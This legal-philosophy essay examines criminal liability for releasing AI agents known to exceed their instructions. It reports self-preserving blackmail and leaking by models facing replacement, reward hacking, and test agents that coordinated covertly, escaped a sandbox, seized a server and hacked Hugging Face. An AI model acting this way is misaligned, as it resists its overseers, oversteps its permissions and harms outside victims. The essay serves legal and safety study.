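# Criminal responsibility for releasing AI agents known to exceed their instructions

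## What must criminal law prove before it blames a person for an AI agent's act?

Criminal responsibility for AI agents concerns whom, if anyone, a court may punish when an AI system does serious harm while working for somebody. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own, such as running commands, sending messages or steering a machine. Criminal law developed to judge people who act directly or with tools. Agents are hard to fit into it because, like tools, they have no legal standing, yet they choose their own next steps. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practising lawyers, attributes the difficulty to this blurred line between a tool and an independent actor. The hardest cases involve people who knew beforehand that their agent sometimes exceeds its instructions and used it anyway.

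The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who asks an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps, chooses a destination, searches for rooms, keeps to the budget and buys the flights. The person sets the goal but leaves the agent to decide how to achieve it.

AI agents sometimes overreach, meaning that they act beyond their instructions or permissions. The Law Commission describes an experiment that the AI developer Anthropic published in June 2025, in which 16 models handled email and confidential files for fictional companies. Some models blackmailed executives or leaked secrets to competitors when the company announced that it would replace the model, or changed its own objectives so that they conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Some did so even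 when their instructions expressly forbade it.

An AI agent can exceed its instructions without anything like rebellion. Developers train many systems by rewarding results, and a system can reach the reward by a route its developers never had in mind. Weigend's *Forms of Robot Liability* retells the story of a drone that its trainers wanted to keep inside a circle. Whenever it strayed out, they switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned to leave the circle whenever it came near the edge, because its trainers would then carry it back.

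A malfunction differs from overreach, though the two can look identical from outside. The Law Commission imagines a cleaning robot that injures an infant. The robot may have misidentified the infant as rubbish, which would be a malfunction. Or every part may have worked, and the robot calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the infant could no longer dirty it. That would be overreach, because the robot pursued its assigned goal by a means its owner would never have accepted. In the Law Commission's example, nobody can establish which happened.

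An agent that faithfully carries out a harmful order has not overreached either. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, gives the old comparison of an owner who orders his dog to attack, where the owner is the criminal and the dog only the means. A real case from 2015 is similar. The creators of Random Darknet Shopper, a program made for an art show, gave it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace, and it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, imagine instead a program meant to buy necessities for college dormitories, at first only from Amazon, that learned to shop elsewhere, broadened what it counted as a necessity, and bought Ecstasy. The original program did roughly what its creators released it to do, but it is much less obvious whom to blame for the imagined one, because it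 overreached.

There are usually several candidates for blame: the developer, which builds and trains the system; the deployer, which puts it to work in public or inside its own business; and the user, who gives it a particular task. One company may fill all three roles, or many more companies may be involved, since other firms often supply the training data, adapt the model to a trade or write the software around it. Sachoulidou's *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* describes such chains with a phrase from political theory, the "problem of many hands", because so many people and departments shape the product that it can be very hard to identify the mistake that mattered.

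### The hospital case

In a hypothetical case, a deployer tells a maintenance agent to restore a client's backups by morning and to touch nothing else. The agent's developer has published tests in which the agent harmed an outside system in 3 of 100,000 tasks. The deployer has read the results. To save time, it removes the step at which a human approves the agent's actions. The agent enters a hospital's server and corrupts records, and a patient dies.

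The test figure counts harm to outside systems of any kind. It isn't a rate of deaths, or of break-ins at hospitals.

A prosecutor would divide this disaster into at least three wrongs: the access to the server, the damage to the records and the death of the patient. Each falls under a different offence, with different things to prove, so the deployer could be guilty of one but not the others.

### The parts of a crime

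The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) is a convenient guide to those lists. The Institute, an association of American judges, professors and practicing lawyers, adopted it in 1962 as a template for legislators to copy. The code is not itself law, but by the Institute's count 34 American states later passed new criminal codes that it influenced in some part.

The *Model Penal Code* requires a voluntary act, or an omission to do something the person was physically able to do, before anyone can be guilty of a crime. An omission on its own is enough only if the definition of the offence makes it so or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. In the hospital case, the deployer's acts are setting the task and removing the approval step. Failing to watch the agent overnight would be an omission, so the prosecutor would first have to identify a duty to watch it.

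The prosecution must also prove mens rea, the state of mind that the offence requires. Just Security explains that this is judged at the time of the act, so the question is what the people at the deployer had in mind when they removed the approval step, even if the result horrified them the next morning. The agent's "knowledge" cannot substitute for theirs. The Law Commission gives the example of an agent that writes to a company's investors and learns that false statements persuade them. No employee reads the messages, so the employees know that the agent is making statements but are unaware of any particular false one.

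Four mental elements cover most offences. Applied to the patient's death, and roughly in the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, they look like this:

| Mental element | Meaning | What the prosecutor would have to prove about the deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Having the harm as one's conscious aim | It wanted the patient to die |
| Knowledge | Being aware that the harm is practically certain to follow | It was aware that a death was practically certain |
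| Recklessness | Being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and taking it anyway | It was aware of such a risk of death and ran it |
| Criminal negligence | Failing, by a gross departure from reasonable care, to notice or guard against a serious risk | It grossly failed to notice or guard against such a risk |

The deployer wanted the backups restored and nothing else affected, so the argument will mostly concern the lower two rows. Under the *Model Penal Code*, if the definition of an offence names no mental element, recklessness is enough but negligence is not, so legislators who want to punish negligence have to write it in. The prosecutor also has to prove a mental element for each material part of the offence separately. For example, proving the deployer was aware that the agent might damage an outside computer does not prove the deployer was aware that somebody might die.

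Some offences, called result offences, also require proof that the conduct caused a particular result. In England, a prosecutor who charges a driver with causing death by careless driving has to prove that the careless driving caused the death. Conduct offences, such as perjury, require no such proof. A witness who knowingly makes a false statement under oath is guilty even if nobody believes it. The death in the hospital case and the damage to the records fall under result offences. Unauthorised access is a conduct offence, because the wrong is entering the server, whether or not anything breaks.

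Where an offence involves a result, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant caused it. The Law Commission describes the usual test in two steps. First, the harm would not have happened but for what the defendant did. Second, it was a reasonably foreseeable consequence. A defendant can also argue that an independent later event broke the chain of causation. Here, the most obvious such event is the agent's own unexpected decision to enter the hospital's server.

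A person can also be guilty of helping with a crime rather than committing it, and the American standard for helping is usually stricter. According to Just Security, aiding and abetting generally requires a deliberate act in support of the crime, intended to make it succeed. Mere awareness that others may misuse a product is not enough. Aiding and abetting also requires an underlying crime, which poses a problem when a machine broke into the server.

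Criminal responsibility is separate from civil liability, in which the patient's family sues for compensation. According to Kingston, a negligence claim normally requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a resulting injury. The family has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, whereas a prosecutor has to prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. The standard of fault is usually lower in civil law as well. The Law Commission points out that in civil negligence even a very small risk can count as reasonably foreseeable, and nobody need have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. Ordinary carelessness is enough for liability, although a defendant who took all reasonable precautions is not liable. Criminal negligence generally requires a gross departure from reasonable care, because conviction brings public condemnation and perhaps prison. The deployer could therefore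 owe the family substantial compensation without having committed a crime.

### Why no court can convict the agent

The agent did the thing that looks most like the crime, but the *Model Penal Code*'s definitions rule out prosecuting it. The code defines an act as a bodily movement, and a person as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. The Law Commission explains that AI systems have no legal personality in England and Wales, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws against AI personhood, whose main effect is to stop judges from recognising it.

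The best-known case for convicting machines is legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), which sets out three models. Under the first, the programmer or user commits the crime through the machine, as an owner does through his dog. Under the second, the programmer or user is liable for an offence that was a natural and probable consequence of his conduct. The third, direct liability, makes the machine itself the offender. Kingston applies this model to speeding, where it is easiest to imagine. Speeding requires no mental element, so on Hallevy's view the program driving the car could itself be guilty. For other crimes, Hallevy argues that once an AI system meets every internal and external element, "there is no reason to prevent imposition of criminal liability upon it". He adds that courts convict corporations, which have neither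 bodies nor minds of their own. In the preface to a later book, he allows that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines yet, but he thinks it is inevitable unless legislators change the basic definitions of criminal law.

The conventional argument against punishing an AI system, as Abbott and Sarch reconstruct it, is that the system has no mental states, so convicting it of a crime that requires intent or recklessness would mean convicting without proof of an element of the crime. It also can't deliberate and weigh reasons, so it can no more be culpable than a small child. Weigend rejects the comparison with corporations. A corporation decides through its managers, who can fear a fine, compensate victims and reform the company. He argues that today's robots can't choose freely, be deterred or feel punished.

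Not everyone accepts this. Weigend reports Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder's view that free will is only something people attribute to one another. On that view, convicting a robot might make sense if society came to expect lawful conduct from robots as it does from people. Weigend thinks that future unlikely but concedes that he can hardly disprove it. Abbott and Sarch also find a coherent theoretical case for punishing AI. A court could impute a developer's state of mind to a system, much as American courts impute an employee's to a company, and the threat of losing a valuable system might make its owners more careful. They still reject the idea because it would require radical legal change with considerable drawbacks, and modest changes to the laws that apply to people would bring most of the same benefits.

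Parts of the conventional case against punishing an AI agent itself are out of date. In 2024 Sachoulidou called AI personhood premature, partly because AI systems could perform only one or a few specific tasks, which no longer fairly describes a leading agent. AI Frontiers argues that an agent with its own goals might respond to the threat of losing money or computing power, whether or not it can feel anything. The practical objections are stronger. The Law Commission warns that developers could use AI systems with legal personality as "liability shields". And if a court convicted the maintenance agent and ordered its deletion, the deployer could run a new copy the same afternoon. For now, a prosecutor can charge only the deployer, the developer and the people who work for them.

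## Why do some people think that nobody is responsible?

Suppose a prosecutor charges the deployer in the hospital case with causing the patient's death. The company's lawyer might reply that nobody there told the agent to enter the hospital's server or knew that it would, and that the records were already corrupt by the time anyone found out. Philosophers have argued over a general version of this defence for more than twenty years. If it succeeds, and the agent can't be guilty either, there is a responsibility gap, in which a machine has done a serious wrong and nobody can justly blame any human for it.

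The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts with ordinary objects, where whoever has control is responsible. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users have no reason to guard against exploding candles.

Learning machines upset this arrangement, because their behaviour changes after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adjusts itself to the flow of passengers. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can truthfully say that the lift had changed its own settings by then. In a more serious example, a robot pet learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a small child.

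Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes every line can read the program and correct it. If she trains a neural network instead, it stores what it learns as numbers she can't interpret, so she can only test it from outside. If the system keeps learning by trial and error while in use, she has to permit errors because it improves through them. If it is also an agent, it may do damage where she isn't looking. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, note that some later writers attribute the problem to the opacity and complexity of these systems instead. On that view, it also arises with an agent that stops learning on release.

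Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft understands the situation and attacks deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow asks who should be put on trial. Unless the programmers were negligent, he thinks that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thinks it would also be unfair to blame the commanding officer, who did not control the choice of target, and that a court cannot sensibly punish the aircraft. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires somebody who can answer for the deaths.

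Without the lifts and bombers, the argument goes like this:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. In some cases, nobody has enough control over a learning machine's particular act, or enough knowledge of it.
3. The machine can't deserve blame.
4. Therefore, some serious wrongs have nobody to answer for them.

Legal writers now apply this argument to AI agents. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, but the agent exceeds its instructions and commits a crime. The user and the developer can both say that they could not have predicted it. In Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026), a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent launches a team of smaller agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. Mukherjee and Chang warn that the user,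 the deployer and the developer can all avoid responsibility by pointing to the agent's autonomy.

### Predicting the kind of act

Few people dispute that blame requires some control. In Kneer and Christen's example, a driver whose wheel comes off is blameless for the damage if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and couldn't have foreseen the fault. A driver whose mechanic had told her that the wheel was loose has just as little control once it comes off, but she is still to blame.

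Sparrow argues that a machine cannot deserve blame because punishment has to make its target suffer, and a machine cannot suffer in a way that would trouble us if we later learned it was innocent. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this, but prosecutors have to look for a human defendant whichever view is right.

The remaining claim, about control and knowledge, is much weaker when the overreach was foreseeable. Matthias anticipates this objection in a footnote, where he grants that people can predict learning machines statistically, for instance that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses this as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because a statistic can't rule out errors. That's true, but blame doesn't normally require certainty. If a man drops bricks off a roof into a busy street, it is no defence that he didn't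 know whom he would hit, or whether he would hit anyone.

The deployer in the hospital case is in a similar position, though its risk was far smaller. It knew from the developer's tests that the agent sometimes harms outside systems, but it could not have predicted which hospital or patient would be affected, or when. At the tested rate of 3 in 100,000, a deployer that gives the agent a million such tasks should expect about 30 incidents. Whether running a risk of that size is reckless depends on the legal test of awareness and on whether anything justified the risk.

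Sparrow concedes that if the manufacturers have told buyers that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who send it into battle anyway. He compares the case to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire accepts that some shells may land off target. But he objects that this treats a smart weapon like a dumb one. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the officer would be held responsible for a choice she did not make.

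Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies with a definition of control. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none of them if she didn't. By this definition, the deployer did not control whether the hospital's records were corrupted, because on most nights the agent would have left the hospital alone when given the same instruction. The deployer did control the *risk* that this agent would harm some outside system, because the risk existed if and only if the deployer set the agent to work. Himmelreich argues that control over a risk of harm is enough to ground responsibility in part, provided that the commander really could have chosen not to deploy.

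He deliberately sets aside the question of what the deployer knew, so his argument would not be enough on its own to hold a deployer responsible if that deployer, unlike the one in the hospital case, had no idea its agent overreached.

Another of Matthias's premises fits the case badly. He argues that nobody can supervise many of these machines because they work too fast or where no expert is available, like a cancer-diagnosis system for regions without a senior pathologist. In the hospital case, supervision was possible until the deployer removed the approval step.

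Sparrow has a deeper worry that better prediction wouldn't remove. He holds that nobody else can be responsible for an act that springs from an agent's own ends. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously, because soldiers and the people who direct them always share responsibility for killing in war. His example is Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old Iraqi girl and murdered her family. Green had needed a waiver for his criminal record to enlist. At a mental health screening before the murders, he said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman blames Green fully, but he also blames the leaders who let him go on soldiering. They had plenty of evidence that he was disposed to violence, though apparently not that he planned this particular crime. A deployer that has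 read its agent's test results is in much the same position.

The comparison works less well for the killing itself. Green was a murderer, and a court could convict him. When an agent kills, it isn't obvious who should bear the share of blame that would have been the soldier's. Schieman regards the weapon as a sophisticated tool and would place all the blame on humans. It's less clear that a commander who took a risk should also bear the blame of someone who chose to kill.

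### Tracing blame back to the release

Philosophers call this strategy tracing. A drunk driver who has passed out at the wheel has no control when his car mounts the pavement. He is to blame because of what he did earlier, when he had control, such as starting to drink with the car keys in his pocket. In the same way, the deployer's fault would lie in removing the approval step and starting the agent, even if nobody was in control when the agent reached the hospital.

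Tracing can establish responsibility only if the person could have foreseen, at the earlier moment, roughly what might follow. It gives no grounds for blaming the parents who bought Matthias's robot pet if they had no reason to expect it to gallop. The case is much stronger against people who released an agent knowing that it exceeded its instructions.

It also helps with Sparrow's analogy of child soldiers. Children in battle make their own decisions, so their commanders don't fully control them, but they are too young to be blamed. Sparrow places autonomous weapons in the same position. But it isn't hard to blame a commander for sending children into battle. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to use children under fifteen to take part actively in hostilities, whatever the children then do. However, the commander's crime is using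 the child, not the killing that the child went on to commit.

The usual objection to tracing is that it makes blame depend on luck, a problem philosophers call moral luck. Imagine 100,000 deployers that read the same test results, remove the same approval step for the same reason, and run one task each overnight. At the tested rate, about three of them will find that their agent damaged an outside system, and the rest will find their backups restored. If people deserve blame only for what they control, all 100,000 seem to deserve the same amount, but only the few whose agents caused damage are likely to face prosecution.

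One response to the luck objection is to blame all deployers who take the same risk equally. The law would then punish the decision to release the agent, whether or not anyone died. Another response is to accept that luck affects punishment, as criminal law does elsewhere. In England, a careless driver who hits nobody faces a fine, while one who makes the same mistake and kills somebody can go to prison. That difference may be hard to defend, but it's no harder to defend for AI agents than for cars. Either way, the objection doesn't restore the responsibility gap, because it affects how much blame the deployer deserves without showing that it deserves none.

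### Sceptics and defenders

Some philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap. Kneer and Christen count Himmelreich, Tigard, Köhler, Roughley and Sauer among them. Even if these sceptics are right about morality, their arguments may not help a prosecutor much. Himmelreich, for example, allows that a person can be responsible without being blameworthy. She may only be answerable, meaning that she has to explain what she did and perhaps apologise, and that is not enough for a criminal conviction.

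Others accept that gaps exist but doubt that they matter. Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case where something that can act but can't bear responsibility does something nobody is responsible for, although a human who did the same would be responsible. He admits that animals fit this definition, so a bear that kills a hiker leaves a responsibility gap, and people seem able to accept this. *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* attributes a similar position to Peter Königs, who thinks that autonomous robots create gaps but that these need not be a problem. This view is more persuasive for a wild bear than for one that somebody knowingly let out of a cage.

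Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, thinks that people will find the gap hard to accept. He cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and in which they care more about giving offenders what they deserve than about deterring others. He expects that as robots cause more harm, people will look for somebody who deserves to suffer for it and often find nobody, which he calls a retribution gap. He fears that this gap will encourage scapegoating and erode trust in the courts, perhaps to the point of vigilantism. It could also give opponents of retributive punishment an opportunity to argue for alternatives.

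Danaher considers the reply that the makers of such robots are reckless. He answers that we don't blame the makers of other useful devices for every misuse, and that it would probably be unfair to blame people for behaviour they could not reasonably have expected. Both points are fair about robots in general, but neither helps a deployer that has read a report of the behaviour in question. He also argues that even if the humans deserve some blame, it may be too little to match the gravity of the harm, and less still for each of them when a large team built the system. That argument does apply to the hospital case.

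Critics have questioned whether the retribution gap is a problem. Kraaijeveld (2020) argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that the desire for retribution can't justify punishing anyone when a robot has done harm and nobody is clearly to blame. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) reports Sætra's view that a clash between people's intuitions and the law is dangerous only if it destabilises legal institutions. Danaher himself concedes that a strict retributivist could be content with the gap, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it.

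The word "gap" also covers several different complaints. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, whose work Kneer and Christen summarise, distinguish four:

- **Culpability gap:** nobody deserves the blame or the legal liability.
- **Moral accountability gap:** the people involved can't understand or explain what the system did.
- **Public accountability gap:** citizens can't get an explanation for a decision by a public agency.
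- **Active responsibility gap:** the people who design and use the system aren't aware, able or motivated enough to meet their obligations.

Criminal courts deal mainly with culpability, but the other problems affect their work. If nobody can reconstruct why the agent entered the hospital's server, the prosecutor will find it harder to prove who was at fault. And a team that doesn't consider itself responsible for the agent's behaviour is more likely to remove an approval step.

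Much of this disagreement is older than AI. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect it to a long dispute about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. Experiments can establish what people's attitudes are, but they can't settle that dispute.

### Whom people blame

Kneer and Christen tested them with a version of Sparrow's story. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or weren't native speakers. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot drops a bomb that kills a whole column of surrendering soldiers. Each participant read one of two versions, chosen at random, in which the pilot was either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2,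 an AI system capable of making its own decisions. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how far the pilot and the general were each causally and morally responsible.

Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, and held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. The table shows both differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

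| | United States | Japan | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 103 | 87 | 117 |
| Less responsibility for the AI pilot than for the human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| More responsibility for the general when he sent the AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The average rating for the AI, EMEX2, was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from it in Japan, which is surprising given Sparrow's claim that people typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible machine. American and German participants held the general clearly responsible only when he had sent the AI, while Japanese participants held him responsible in both versions. Even so, the general who sent the AI received less blame than the human pilot. The average for pilot and general together barely changed between versions, as if participants had shifted some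 of the pilot's blame to the general.

Kneer and Christen take this as evidence for Danaher's desire for retribution, but they asked about responsibility, not punishment, so they inferred the wish to punish. They also used only one scenario, in which, as they describe it, nobody had warned the general about EMEX2. A warning would presumably increase his share of the blame, but the experiment didn't test that.

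People's willingness to blame the machine could matter in court, because lay people help to decide serious criminal cases in all three countries. A defendant might gain by directing these lay people's anger at the agent. Danaher warns that manufacturers could design robots to attract blame. He cites a study in which people held more humanoid robots more responsible, which would give a company a reason to make its robots look more human.

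### Three ways for the law to leave a gap

*Responsibility Gaps*, a review of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility can be assigned under leading theories and how much people strongly feel should be assigned. A gap can therefore be partial.

In the hospital case, no one might be found guilty, because a court might acquit the deployer of every charge on the grounds that the agent made the decision, while the developer escapes liability because it published its tests. Filler (2026) warns of a related danger in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, that military commanders may use machines as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgment.

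Alternatively, someone is guilty, but of a lesser crime than the harm suggests. For example, a patient might die and the deployer be guilty only of a minor regulatory offence. A prosecutor might consider manslaughter if a human contractor had broken into the server and corrupted the records himself, but that contractor would have chosen to break in, whereas the deployer took a risk that its agent would. The lesser conviction may therefore be what the deployer deserves, and it leaves a gap only if the deployer's fault was worse than the offence implies.

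Finally, a court may convict the wrong person, which is the scapegoating that Danaher fears. This problem is easy to miss because the case ends in a conviction. For example, a court might convict the junior engineer on duty that night because the logs show that he started the agent, although his managers had removed the approval step and never showed him the test results.

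## What had developers and deployers foreseen, and how exactly must they foresee it?

Whether the deployer in the hospital case deserves blame depends largely on what it could foresee, and that changes with the description. Before the agent started work, the deployer might have foreseen any of these events:

- An agent will do something unexpected.
- An agent will enter an outside system without permission.
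- This agent will enter this hospital's server tonight.

Anyone who has used an AI agent knows that it will sometimes do something unexpected. If that knowledge were enough for guilt, everybody who ran an agent would count as having foreseen every disaster it could cause. But a law that required them to foresee which hospital would be affected would acquit everyone. The deployer's knowledge, which came from the developer's tests, was more specific than the first standard requires and less specific than the second.

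In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) examines the same problem in American negligence law, under which injured people sue for compensation. He expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms, while defendants point to the particular chain of events and call it too remote or too novel. If the court accepts the narrow description, the claim fails, and the agent's unpredictability protects the company that built it. In one of his examples, an agent that schedules operations wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies. No developer could have predicted that mistake about that patient, but a developer could expect a scheduling agent to sometimes rank patients wrongly.

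It isn't settled how specifically American courts will describe the harm when they decide whether an AI agent's developers or deployers could have foreseen it. Abungu cites van der Merwe and colleagues, who find it unclear how judges will decide whether an injury was unforeseeable, and he thinks two courts could disagree about the same accident. He wants American courts to reason from categories of harm instead of mechanisms, and so to treat it as foreseeable that an autonomous agent may physically injure someone through misalignment (pursuing something its makers did not intend), malfunction or misuse.

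That category is so broad that it covers almost any injury an agent could cause. Abungu therefore uses it only to decide whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care, a question that in some states depends heavily on foreseeability. The court would still examine the facts closely to decide whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury. He justifies the change by arguing that AI is opaque because developers choose designs that perform well over designs they can understand. He thinks it unfair to let them escape liability by pleading that they did not understand the result.

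### Why criminal law asks for more

Abungu is writing about tort law, and a prosecutor can't simply apply his conclusions to a criminal case. A civil court asks what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. The test for criminal negligence is similar, but the carelessness must be gross. Recklessness depends on what the defendant actually foresaw.

The offence charged also determines what kind of harm the defendant must have foreseen. For reckless homicide, that harm is death, though not the death of anyone in particular.

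The tests in the hospital case point only to a risk to outside systems. The prosecutor would want evidence connecting that risk with a death, such as a client list that included clinics, or an email in which an engineer asked what else the agent could reach from the client's network.

Abungu's argument about design choices doesn't help much in showing what a developer foresaw. A developer that chose an opaque design may well deserve to pay for the resulting accidents, but choosing that design doesn't make anyone at the company aware of a particular danger.

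### What OpenAI knew, and when

The fullest public record of what a company knew about its agents concerns OpenAI. In July 2026, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both developer and deployer because it had built the agents and was running them itself. Most of what follows comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

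The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. The agents were supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet.

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without several safeguards that its public products have: the filters that block dangerous hacking, the standard instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that checks risky actions before they happen. It relied on the sandbox and its security monitoring to catch anything that went wrong.

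| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | Began leaving one another notes on a shared internal server. By May 26, some had found a way onto the internet. | Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and saw forbidden internet access. |
| June 26 to July 4 | Took administrator control of the server during an ExploitGym run. | On June 27, an alert led responders to the evaluation. On-call staff advised that it did not have to stop. |
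| July 4 to 7 | Used the server so heavily that it went down. | On July 5, responders found the takeover and took the server offline. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, after repairs. |
| July 8 to 13 | Reached the internet by a different route and broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not know. |
| July 16 to 17 | | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
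| July 19 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems. | An alert started an investigation. |
| July 20 to 21 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, informed Hugging Face and then told the public. |

OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the period from July 7 to July 13. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent some 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of these agents went on to join the attack. OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

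The two investigations differ over the agents' aim. OpenAI says they were looking for the test's solutions online. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, this was reward hacking, which means earning a reward by an unintended route, as Weigend's drone did. OpenAI had published work on reward hacking a decade earlier, so it could certainly foresee that its agents would cheat. A prediction that they would break into another company to do so would be much more specific.

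Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says in its technical report that its own alert came first, on July 19, though that alert concerned the break-in at OpenAI itself. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack on its systems. Either way, OpenAI had read about that attack before it suspected its own agents. Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it never alerted the researchers running the test to what their agents were doing.

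### How much of this counts as foresight

Much of OpenAI's report covers what the company learned after the attack. Its researchers reviewed records of millions of earlier runs and found that cheating and probing the surroundings for weaknesses had both become more common during the training that produced the prototype, which had sometimes rewarded the probing. They also built a new test and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A prosecutor could use these findings to show what OpenAI knew from August onwards, but they don't prove what anybody there knew in early July.

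The earlier evidence is weaker but still counts against OpenAI. On June 27, responders knew that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network, but the evaluation continued. On July 5, they discovered that agents had taken over the server, and two days later the company resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response.

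The defence's best argument also comes from the July events. Before testing resumed, OpenAI removed the login that the agents had shared, blocked the route they had used and reported the flaw to the server's maker. The agents then escaped through another flaw that nobody had known about. A person who honestly believes he has removed a danger may not be aware that it remains, even if the belief is careless.

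That defence depends on describing what happened narrowly. No one at OpenAI could have foreseen the agents exploiting an unknown flaw in that way. But agents had already reached the internet in May and taken over a server in June, so it was easy to foresee that they might find another way out. OpenAI was also using ExploitGym to test how well they could hack. Anyone who knew both facts could have worked out that agents that got out might attack somebody.

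A closer precedent came in May, when agents in unrelated training work found Hugging Face login tokens that their owners had left exposed online and used some of them to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. But if an employee noticed it at the time, that person could have foreseen something very close to what happened.

It is harder to say who knew all this. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or of the significance of the agents' communication. An internal team had seen part of the problem in May, and on-call staff saw another part in June. To convict an individual of recklessness, a prosecutor has to find someone who knew enough and had some say over whether the tests went ahead. The employee who handled the June alert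 may have known nothing about the May incident.

Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm put the case against OpenAI more bluntly at a Senate hearing. He suggested taking any of the long reports on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, would read like a criminal indictment that included the defendant's confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The substitution conveys well how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies a guilty human mind, which a prosecutor would have trouble finding.

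### What California alleges

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The case is civil, so nobody can go to prison for losing it. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public about it. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, surrender profits and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation.

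In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges foresight of a category, much as Abungu recommends, and doesn't claim that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack on Hugging Face.

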